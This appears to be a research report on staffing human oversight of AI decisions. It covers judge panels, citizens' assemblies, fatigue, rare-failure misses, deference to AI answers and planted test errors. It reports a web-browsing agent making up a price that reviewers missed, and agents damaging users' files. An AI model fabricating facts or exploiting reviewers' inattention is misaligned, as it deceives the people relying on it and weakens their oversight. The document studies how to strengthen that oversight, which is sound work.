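
Many cases are easy, and a fixed-size panel wastes time on them. A staged panel starts small and adds judges only if the first ones disagree or are unsure.

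In the simplest version, two judges hear the case first, and a third decides only if they disagree. Two independent judges who are each right 88% of the time disagree in 21% of cases, so a case needs 2.2 judges on average. The accuracy is the same as for a full panel of three, 96.0%, because a third vote cannot change the result when the first two agree. The average case takes 22 minutes of judging instead of 30.

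A panel of five can also stop early. Its judges vote one after another, without seeing earlier votes, until one answer has three votes. This takes 3.4 judges on average and gives the same 98.6% accuracy as having all five vote.

A panel would take less of judges' time if it started with one judge and added two only when that judge was unsure. In the data from Khan and colleagues, judges were confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right, compared with about 77% of the rest. If two more judges join only on the doubtful cases, and each of them is also right 77% of the time, overall accuracy is about 91%, with an average of 1.7 judges per case.

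Staged panels detect mistakes only when judges disagree, so they miss the mistakes that judges share. In the example where 8% of debates are misleading, two judges agree on the wrong answer in 7.5% of all cases, compared with 1.4% when their mistakes are independent, and the scheme closes all of those cases. The judges also disagree in 9% of cases instead of 21%, so a manager who looked only at costs and rates of agreement would conclude that the scheme had improved.

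*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of larger panels. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two take each side on 95% of questions. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers that share to 63% and raises the chance that all 14 are wrong from about one in 20 million to about one in 67.

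Some cases where the first two judges agree therefore need a second look too. Sending a random 5% of them to two new judges, who read a fresh debate, adds less than one minute to the average case. This doesn't correct many individual mistakes, but it lets the developer estimate how often the first pair agreed on the wrong answer.

### How many hours existing lay bodies supply

In the earlier example, a system makes a billion decisions a day and people judge 10,000 of them. If twelve people judged each case, as on a traditional trial jury, the work would take a total of 20,000 hours a day.

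Few existing institutions with lay members supply anything like that. The following estimates assume six working hours a day.

| Body | People | Days each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small citizens' council | 15 | 1–2 | 90–180 |
| Average citizens' jury or panel in OECD data | 34 | 4.1 | about 840 |
| Average citizens' assembly in OECD data | 90 | 18.8 | about 10,200 |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–2018 | 99 | 24 | about 14,300 |
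| French climate convention, 2019–2020 | 150 | 21 | 18,900 |
| Ostbelgien's assemblies in one year | up to 150 | 6 | up to 5,400 |
| Magistrates in England and Wales in one year | about 14,500 | at least 13 | about 1.1 million |
| Jurors in US state courts in one year | about 1.5 million | 3 (assumed) | about 27 million |

The French climate convention was one of the largest citizens' assemblies so far. Its 150 members met for seven three-day sessions over nine months and proposed ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions. If judging took 20,000 hours a day, all their work would not cover one day. The Irish assembly met on 12 weekends and dealt with five subjects, including abortion, so its members together spent an average of about 2,900 hours on each.

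Some governments have made citizens' assemblies permanent. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has a standing council of 24 citizens that can call up to three assemblies a year, each with up to 50 members. If three full assemblies each met for three weekends, they would supply 5,400 hours a year. Paris has a standing assembly of 100 residents. If its members gave one weekend a month, they would supply 14,400 hours a year.

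Citizens' assemblies are also expensive. The French convention cost about €5.4 million, or roughly €290 for each hour of a member's time. Payments to members, at about €86 a day, made up only 5% of the total. The rest covered costs such as travel, hotels, facilitators and expert speakers. Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members and met over six weekends, cost about £520,000, or £67 an hour. At the French rate, 20,000 hours of members' time a day would cost about €2.1 billion a year.

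Courts pay much less for lay people's time, partly because jury service is compulsory. US federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, or a little over $8 an hour, not counting the cost of running the courtroom or the wages jurors lose. Magistrates decide most criminal cases in England and Wales. They are volunteers without legal qualifications who receive expenses but no salary, and they usually sit in groups of two or three with a legal adviser. Germany has about 60,000 lay members of criminal courts, who sit beside professional judges. If each served 12 days a year, they would supply about 4.3 million hours.

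American juries already take up about 74,000 hours a day, averaged over the year, if the typical juror serves for three days. A country could therefore supply 20,000 hours a day if it treated AI oversight as a civic duty on the scale of jury service. It is less clear whether citizens would accept compulsory service to check private companies' products.

### Closing the gap

A citizens' assembly with 100 members who meet for four six-hour days supplies 2,400 person-hours. A demand of 20,000 person-hours a day would use that up in less than three hours. Meeting that demand for a year would take about 3,000 such assemblies, with more than 300,000 members.

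Smaller panels save the most time and lose the least accuracy. Using three judges per case takes 5,000 hours a day instead of 20,000, and a staged panel with the same accuracy takes about 3,700. Magistrates in England and Wales already give a similar amount of time, averaging about 3,100 hours a day.

The next option is to judge fewer cases. Cutting the sample from 10,000 cases a day to 1,000 reduces the staged panel's hours to about 370 a day. However, finding a rare failure then takes ten times as long. A failure that affects 0.001% of decisions takes 300 days to find instead of 30.

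Paid part-time work would supply hours more steadily than an assembly that meets for a few weekends. The comparison of the four schemes below assumes that each judge works ten hours a week for 46 weeks a year, at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid. It excludes time for training and for replacing people who leave.

| Cases a day | Judges per case | Hours a day | Part-time judges | Wages per year |
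|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 20,000 | about 15,900 | $256 million |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5,000 | about 4,000 | $64 million |
| 10,000 | 2, or 3 if they disagree | about 3,700 | about 2,900 | $47 million |
| 1,000 | 2, or 3 if they disagree | about 370 | about 290 | $4.7 million |

A large AI company could afford any of these. Part-time judges cost far less per hour than assembly members because they can work from home and don't need facilitators or hotel rooms. But people who depend on an AI company for part of their income lose some of the independence that makes lay judges attractive. A public body could employ them and charge the company, much as some regulators collect fees from the firms they supervise.

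### Citizen oversight juries

Political theorists disagree about which tasks suit people chosen by lot. Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), argues that they should review specific decisions rather than make laws. He is writing about government officials who favour private interests, but the division of labour he proposes is similar to the one in AI debate.

Bagg's citizen oversight jury would work much like a trial jury. It would convene for a few days, or a few weeks at most, and anyone drawn by lot would have to serve. The jurors would hear advocates for two opposing sides and answer a narrow yes-or-no question under a standard of proof fixed in advance. For a defence contract, they might decide whether the challengers had proved beyond reasonable doubt that the supplier manipulated the officials who awarded it. A review could begin when an outside group appealed, or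 automatically for contracts above a certain value. The jury might overturn the decision or only refer it to judges or experts.

Random selection has three advantages, according to Bagg. Powerful interests can't influence who serves. Jurors have no political career to protect and no hope of a well-paid job in the industry they are judging. They also lack some of the blind spots that officials acquire by working among people with similar views. A legislature chosen by lot would start with the same advantages, but Bagg thinks it would lose them through training. Its members would need years to form independent opinions on how to weigh health spending against defence and taxes, and whoever trained them would gain enormous influence. Jurors with a narrow question need only days, and the two advocates can supply most of the information. Both advocates are openly partisan, so neither can present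 their own interest as neutral advice.

That argument applies to AI debate only if the advocates are real rivals. Two copies of the same model might leave out the same facts, and the company that trained them would control everything the jury heard. An outside group with its own debater and access to the records would be closer to what Bagg has in mind.

He responds to doubts about competence by arguing that critics exaggerate how badly jurors handle expert testimony. He takes more seriously the objection that every new body with a veto makes change harder. A jury with a veto over AI products could block a useful one as easily as a harmful one, and a competitor could bring challenges merely to cause delay. A minimum standard for bringing a case would help, but someone would have to set that standard.

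Such juries are too slow for routine sampling. Twelve people sitting for five days spend 360 hours on one case, so 10,000 cases a day would take 3.6 million hours daily. Juries make more sense for a few high-stakes disputes, such as whether an AI should go on approving a certain kind of insurance claim after complaints about wrongful refusals. One jury a week would take 18,720 hours a year, about as many as the French climate convention used.

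### Judging the same question three times

*Scaling Representative Deliberation* (June 2026) proposes a way to test whether citizens' verdicts are reliable. Changing panels are drawn at random from a large pool of citizens who are openly nominated and vetted only for their ability to reason. Each decision goes through three blind rounds of judging, which are compared to see whether the verdict replicates.

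If three independent panels disagree about the same case, the organisers know that the first verdict depended on who happened to serve. When the pool is evenly split on whether an AI's medical advice was acceptable, all three panels will agree only a quarter of the time.

The proposal includes a proof that this kind of repetition cannot reveal a bias in the whole pool. Suppose 70% of the pool wrongly believes that a certain drug dose is dangerous. A random panel of 11 reaches the wrong verdict 92% of the time, so all three panels agree on it 78% of the time. If 70% of the pool were right instead, all three panels would agree on the right verdict equally often, so no number of further panels can distinguish the two cases.

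Organisers need information from outside the pool to find such a bias, such as cases with known answers or judges recruited in another way. Questions of value have no answer key, so organisers can at most compare the pool with the wider public. Vetting for reasoning ability could itself create a bias if people who pass the test tend to hold different opinions from people who fail it.

Having several panels judge each case also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes per judgment, three panels of 11 would spend a total of five and a half hours on each case, or 55,000 hours a day for 10,000 daily cases. A developer could instead have one panel of three judge each case and repeat only a random 1% of cases with other panels. This would show how much verdicts depend on chance and take a small fraction of the time.

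### Judging cases or writing rules

An assembly can affect far more decisions by writing a rule than by judging cases one at a time. The average citizens' assembly in the OECD data takes about 10,200 hours of its members' time. In those hours, members could make about 61,000 ten-minute judgments or write one set of rules that an AI applies to a billion decisions a day.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels of public power over such rules, using rules about AI persuasion as an example. At level 0, the company writes the rules alone. At level 1, an assembly gives advice that the company interprets as it likes. At level 2, the assembly writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a set procedure. At level 3, the assembly's rules are binding if they are feasible. At level 4, the process starts automatically when a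 certain condition is met. At level 5, the public process also controls when and how the rules can change. A 2023 experiment by Anthropic was arguably at level 1. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI, and Anthropic trained a research model on them. Anthropic later used one of the principles in training a model that it released.

The number of assemblies needed depends on how broad a subject each one covers. Kyi and colleagues, who want assemblies to decide when companies may collect personal data, recommend ruling on one purpose at a time, such as advertising, rather than on each company. The assembly can then add conditions for particular kinds of company. An assembly on purchases by AI could likewise set a single spending limit for all AI travel agents, shopping assistants and household robots.

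Bagg's objection to legislatures chosen by lot also applies to these assemblies, because their task is more open-ended than a jury's and gives organisers more chances to steer it. Kyi and colleagues, however, cite research that found mini-publics hard to manipulate through the way elites present an issue. The disagreement is partly about how open the task is. Bagg thinks the successful Irish assemblies are best understood as oversight, in which citizens evaluate specific proposals that others put on the agenda. So an assembly that chooses between three draft rules on AI purchases would be easier to defend against his objection than one that writes rules from scratch.

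People chosen by lot can also influence an AI without writing rules or ruling on disputes. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery to pick 145 people from those who had rated AI answers for an existing dataset. Together, the 145 resembled US adults in seven respects, including age, education and religion. The researchers then trained small language models on the panel's preferences alone. These models followed a list of 75 principles, produced earlier by a separate representative group, better than models trained on everyone's ratings, even though they learned from less data. If this holds for larger models, a developer could use fewer judgment-hours in training by choosing the judges more carefully. However, the panel was not a true sample of US adults, because some of its members lived in other countries.

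People can still disagree about what a general rule covers. An assembly might decide that an AI must not make a purchase "that the customer would clearly not want". Someone would still have to decide whether a non-refundable flight at two thirds of the usual price breaks that rule, and the answer may depend on the customer's passport, budget and earlier messages. A more precise rule, such as a €200 limit on purchases without permission, needs less interpretation but forbids some good purchases and allows some bad ones. The assembly also can't foresee every product an AI will be able to buy next year. The more the rule relies on words like "clearly", the more individual cases juries will still have to decide, which reduces the saving of 10,200 hours.

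## Fatigue, inattention and reliance on the AI's answer

The totals so far count every hour of judging equally, but an extra hour can catch far fewer mistakes than the hour before it. Attention can fade over a session, and people tend to overlook things that rarely occur, such as a bad decision after a thousand good ones. Judges also often accept the AI's answer when they are unsure of their own.

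The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A break may restore a tired judge's attention, but it doesn't make failures less rare, and a rested judge can still defer to an AI.

### Attention over a session

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals, such as the hand of a clock-like device jumping two steps instead of one. In a later monograph he showed that people missed more signals after the first half hour, whether they had to see or hear them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on this decline, which has appeared in a wide range of tasks.

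Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. Watchers might become less able to tell a signal from its background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they might see as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, which is a shift in criterion. Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions on this. Klein and Feltmate suggest more simply that people stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or have turned away. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say that explaining it remains a central problem.

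Whether an oversight scheme can recover missed failures depends on why the judge missed them. Suppose a judge who misses 12% of failures and wrongly flags 12% of good cases becomes less willing to flag cases, and now misses 30% of failures. The standard statistical model of such decisions implies that false alarms fall to about 3%. This judge can still tell good from bad, so the scheme could recover some of the missed failures by asking for a confidence rating and sending hesitant approvals to a second person. But if the judge has stopped reading, neither the verdict nor the confidence rating contains any information about whether a case is a failure.

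These experiments are an imperfect guide to judging debates. Mackworth's watchers had nothing to do for most of the session, while a debate judge reads, decides and usually writes an explanation every ten minutes, so a judge's attention may last longer. Someone who clicks through an agent's requests for permission is much closer to the clock-watchers' situation.

### Decision fatigue in courts and on helplines

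Decision fatigue is the separate idea that making decisions is itself tiring, and that tired people fall back on the easiest or safest option. The best-known evidence is Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's 2011 study of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break the share returned to about 65%.

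Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the cases behind this large effect weren't heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will have mostly refusals at the end of the session. His simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the drop without any fatigue.

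Later studies with more data found much smaller effects or none. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) examined bail and release decisions in a large American city. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner but did not recover afterwards, although they should have if rest and food restored the judges. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested healthcare staff for decision fatigue, using an analysis they had fixed in advance, and found no evidence of it.

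The parole study is therefore a weak basis for predicting how lay judges of AI will behave. The cautious option in that study was also to refuse parole, whereas the easy option for someone reviewing an AI's actions is usually to approve them. A similar effect, if it is real, could therefore lead reviewers to approve harmful actions.

### Missing failures because they are rare

The evidence that people miss rare targets is stronger. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were as easy to see as before, and only their frequency had changed.

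People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They report that in earlier work, rarity alone could raise the share of targets missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern to untrained people, so expertise doesn't remove the effect.

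The main cause seems to be a shift in criterion, meaning that people demand more evidence before they report a target as targets become rarer. They may also give up the search sooner. Some of this is reasonable, since a doubtful shape on an X-ray is less likely to be a weapon if weapons are rare. But a rule that keeps the total number of errors low can still be bad if a missed weapon does far more harm than a needless bag search.

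Missed failures add to the hours needed to oversee an AI. At a failure rate of 0.1%, judges who catch every failure they see need to review 3,000 cases, which takes 500 hours, for a 95% chance of catching one. If they miss 35% of failures, they need about 4,600 cases and 770 hours. A safer AI increases the hours further, because judges have to review more cases to see each failure and are more likely to miss it.

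A second judge may not help much. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other often missed it too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe the evidence on double searching as mixed. Two judges who read the same transcript and both expect to find nothing wrong have two reasons to make the same mistake.

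In several recent experiments, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. People seem to learn to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" verdicts. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target instead. Most judges of an AI's decisions would get no immediate feedback, because nobody yet knows the right answer. They might therefore miss fewer rare failures than airport screeners do, but they might also begin to flag harmless decisions. All these experiments used items such as letters, bags or medical images, and the size of either effect in written arguments is unknown.

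### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence on oversight, because many of them ask a person for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

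A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They evidently do object when they have a larger decision to consider, although many of those rejections probably reflected taste rather than danger.

To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

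That is the closest thing to a measured fatigue curve for AI oversight, but it has several weaknesses. Anthropic published it to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had no files of their own to lose. Each person also saw only one dangerous command, so the effects of rarity and fatigue are hard to separate. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests is more tired but also has more reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

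People who tire of prompts can also switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even if an oversight scheme forbids its judges to switch prompts off, they can still click "approve" without reading.

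Better prompts improve the verdicts but take more time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 decisions by 80 people about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With a bare description of the next action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and typically took 16 seconds per decision. When the screen showed the assembled evidence from earlier steps, they approved 24% and typically took 33 seconds.

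Spending twice as long on each request thus cut the number of unsafe approvals by more than half. But when there are more requests than anyone could read, a reviewer with fixed hours could reject about a fifth more unsafe requests per hour using the bare prompts, because they would get through twice as many. Bare prompts might therefore be good enough for a random sample used only to find examples of failure. The slower version is clearly better when each approval lets an irreversible action through.

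Reviewers can also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22%.

The agents may have improved, since their developers updated them during the same period. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they could not rule this out. They argue for habituation because approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months. Still, a reviewer could reasonably comment less on code that needed fewer comments. If habituation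 is the explanation, an hour's rest is unlikely to reverse it, because it built up over many weeks.

### Errors that look like reasonable work

Attentive people can also miss an error because the AI's work looks sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies using an agent that browses the web. The participants worked for a large technology company, so they were probably more familiar with such systems than most lay judges would be.

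In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. The invented price was a single line in a long record of searches, screenshots and summaries. Three of those six participants noticed it, but none of them got the correct answer.

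The second study compared several ways of shortening that record. When the agent's answer was wrong, people who saw a flowchart of its steps recognised the error 39% of the time. People who saw a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, along with the agent's assumptions, recognised it 65% of the time, but spent about two minutes longer on each wrong answer. Several participants who missed errors explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a flowchart makes it easy to approve the process without noticing a mistake in one of its steps.

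The final study tested an improved version of the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is a particular problem for schemes that call a second judge only when the first is unsure, because no second judge is called when the first misses an error but feels confident.

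### Deferring to the AI

A judge who can't find a mistake still has to give a verdict, and the AI's own answer is an obvious fallback. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each one, they gave their own estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

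Participants were right on 73% to 74% of the questions after roughly 1,700 hours of research. Accepting every answer from the model unread would have been slightly more accurate, at 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but the list did not help. On questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the points would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

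Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated the absence of a contradiction as support. One participant who had studied a medical question found nothing that disputed the AI and decided it must be correct. Tiredness is not an obvious explanation, because people had weeks to finish and were explicitly trying to verify the answer.

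Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Much of the gain could have come from people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who asked it nothing did best. These findings weaken the experiment as evidence that laypeople can supervise a stronger system by questioning it.

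If a judge knows a share k of the answers, and the AI is right on a share a of the rest, this strategy has an accuracy of

k + (1 − k)a

With k at 20% and a at 75%, the judge is right 80% of the time, five points more than the AI. That gain comes entirely from catching the AI's mistakes on familiar questions. On the other 80% of questions, the judge copies the AI's answer, and the time spent adds nothing. An AI much more capable than its judges will rarely be wrong about things they already know, so even the five-point gain tends to disappear.

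A larger panel doesn't solve this, because members who defer will all defer to the same answer. Debate might help by presenting both sides with equal force and hiding which one the AI would have chosen. Recchia and colleagues say that the judge ideally wouldn't know which side the AI prefers, but they doubt that oversight will always meet this ideal. For example, judges who are asked whether a seemingly competent and helpful AI is also safe can guess what the AI would say.

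### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If reviews become less reliable as they accumulate, sending a person more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explores this with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Software gives each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a simulated reviewer examines the rest.

The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on the reviewer load, meaning the number of cases the person has already reviewed in the session, with the current case included in the count:

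r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20% at the sixty-fifth review, where it stays. The fiftieth review, for example, is 25 over capacity, so its reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 50%.

Extra reviews quickly lose value. By the sum of these reliabilities, the first 80 reviews are worth about 52 perfect ones, and the remaining 45 of the 125 are worth only nine.

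Even though a weak review is better than none, full review can do harm because harmless actions can push a dangerous one later in the queue, where the reviewer is more likely to miss it. A dangerous action that arrives as the reviewer's twentieth case is certain to be caught. If the software also sends 30 harmless actions ahead of it, the same action becomes the fiftieth case and has a 50% chance of getting through.

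In Turan's simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% at the best setting, where the reviewer saw 64% of actions. Turan also tested a lower and a higher capacity.

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through under full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
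| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This study had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the advantage of partial review follows from that assumption. A different curve would change the best share of actions to review, and a reviewer who never tired would do best by reviewing all of them. Turan labelled two thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, a far higher share than in normal use.

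The best share of actions to review also depends on their order. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions and work down, harmless ones would no longer delay the review of dangerous ones, and full review would do at least as well as partial review. This is impossible when an agent is waiting for permission, because its requests arrive one at a time, but it is easy when people judge a sample of decisions after the AI has acted.

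Anthropic's experiment suggests that the simulated reviewer is much too accurate at the start. Real testers caught 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, while the simulation assumes 100%. Their rate later fell to 5%, a steeper relative fall than the simulation assumes by the fiftieth review, but the low starting point is the larger problem. Even if every session had ended before the testers tired, they would have missed more than four out of five dangerous commands.

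### Load caps and breaks

A load cap limits how many cases one person may judge in a session. The main evidence for a cap is Turan's simulation and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data, but neither establishes what the limit should be. A cap of 25 would allow more than four hours of judging debates but less than seven minutes of answering bare permission prompts.

The cap may make little difference for debates, because someone who works ten hours a week in two-hour sessions judges about 12 per session, already fewer than 25. For permission prompts, the cap would require a constant supply of fresh reviewers, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of prompts. For example, an agent could ask once about a whole plan, since users seem to take plans more seriously than individual prompts.

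The evidence for breaks is better. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in attention, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. These results come from people watching for simple signals, but breaks take little enough time to be worth using anyway. Five minutes' rest after every three debates raises the paid time per judgment from ten minutes to a little under 12.

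### Rotation

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of the AI's work, and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI help, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

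These proposals are untested. Rotating judges fits the evidence on habituation better than giving them short breaks, because rotation interrupts a habit that forms over weeks. It would help less with rare failures, since new judges soon learn how seldom anything goes wrong, and each of them needs training. Falling review times can mean that judges are paying less attention, but they can also mean that judges have learned the job, which is why court staff decide default judgments faster than beginners do. A manager would need to know whether the faster judges were also missing more errors.

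### Planted errors

The simplest way to find out whether judges are catching errors is to plant cases with known errors among the real ones. Airport security already does this with software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the threat was artificial. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training.

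Planted cases may also improve detection by making failures seem more common. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. In one block of 250 displays, 10% contained a T. In another, the researchers added 50 displays and gave the students the right answer after each added display. About half of the students saw the extra displays scattered through the block, always with a T. The others saw them together in the middle of the block, and half of these displays contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than in the ordinary block, with no increase in false alarms, and searched a little longer before deciding that there was no T.

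The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter helped them find that letter much more than the other. An oversight team could plant invented prices or faked sources, which it knows AI systems produce. This might make judges better at finding those errors without helping them notice a kind of failure nobody has anticipated.

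*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared double screening, in which two people searched each image, with planted cases, in which one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. The total workload was the same in both. In their more realistic experiment, planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms. People became more willing to report a target but not clearly better at recognising one, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

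Planting cases may save few hours of judges' time. Suppose adding one planted case for every five real ones cuts the share of failures that judges miss from 35% to 20%. If 0.1% of real cases are failures, a developer would need 3,750 real cases and 750 planted ones for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The total is 4,500 cases, compared with about 4,600 without planting.

The better reason to plant errors is to measure how many the judges miss. If a part-time judge sees 12 planted cases a week, ten weeks of results are enough to estimate a miss rate of 35% to within about nine percentage points. Pooling the results of 100 such judges gives a far more precise estimate in a single week. If judges miss a third of planted errors, the developer can adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the misses, provided that real failures are about as hard to spot. Planted actions must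 be harmless if a judge approves them, as they were in Anthropic's experiment.

Mackworth found that giving people feedback on their performance reduced the decline in their attention. But feedback that confirms one harmless case after another may teach judges to expect no failures. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids most of this problem.

### Pay for accuracy

Planted errors would also let a scheme pay judges for catching them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect in visual search. It is less certain that this applies to AI oversight. Recchia and colleagues noted that researchers had used bonuses for good answers in earlier oversight experiments but had seldom studied whether they worked.

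A bonus for overall accuracy would reward judges who approve everything without reading. If 0.1% of decisions are failures, such a judge is right 99.9% of the time, more often than a judge who reads carefully but gets 12% of cases wrong. A better bonus would pay a large amount for each planted error caught and deduct a smaller amount for each good case wrongly flagged, in proportion to the harm done by missing an error and by flagging a good case.

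Paying lay judges can increase their effort but not their knowledge. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes on each question and still could not tell when the model was wrong about surgery or contract law. A bonus might even have encouraged them to defer to the model, since accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have earned them slightly more than trusting their own research.

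## Recruiting, training and replacing lay judges

Bonuses and planted errors work only on people who have joined a scheme and stayed in it. An organiser has to recruit and train each judge before they judge a case, and find a replacement when they leave. The factor r accounts for these hours, which are additional to H.

### Who accepts an invitation

Most people invited to join a mini-public decline. Lever's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* cites a 2017 study in which acceptance averaged 15%. The rate was about 4% for the larger and more demanding assemblies and reached 30% in a couple of exceptional cases. Judging AI decisions for ten hours a week would take 460 hours a year, compared with about 126 hours for each member of the French climate convention. Acceptance could therefore fall below 4%, although a wage of $35 an hour might make up for some of the burden.

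Organisers make up for refusals by sending many letters. For Germany's assembly on nutrition, they wanted to send 20,000, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). At acceptance rates between 4% and 15%, that would produce 800 to 3,000 volunteers. Organisers need far more volunteers than seats because the final group must match the population in several ways at once. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that a medium-sized assembly typically has 20 to 30 quotas, such as a requirement that 20 to 23 of 100 members have a college degree.

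Postage is a fairly small part of the cost. Suppose a letter costs $2 and organisers choose one volunteer in four. Recruiting one judge then takes about 27 letters ($53) if 15% of recipients volunteer, or 100 letters ($200) if 4% do. Even $200 is less than a judge is paid for six hours.

Low acceptance does more harm by changing who serves. Volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the public, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). Quotas can correct for age and education, but not for characteristics that organisers don't record. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues note in *Fair Enough?* that members of mini-publics also tend to be more engaged than the average person with politics or the issue under debate. For AI oversight, the equivalent would be an interest in technology. If half the public has this interest and accepts 20% of invitations, and the other half accepts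 5%, 80% of volunteers will be interested in technology. A panel with the right mix of ages could still consist mostly of enthusiasts.

The method of drawing the final group has some effect on how representative it is. De Azevedo and Gölz designed a lottery that gives every group of volunteers that meets the quotas the same chance of selection. When they tested it on real assembly data with one set of quotas left out, such as those for age, it met the missing quotas by chance more often than the usual algorithms did.

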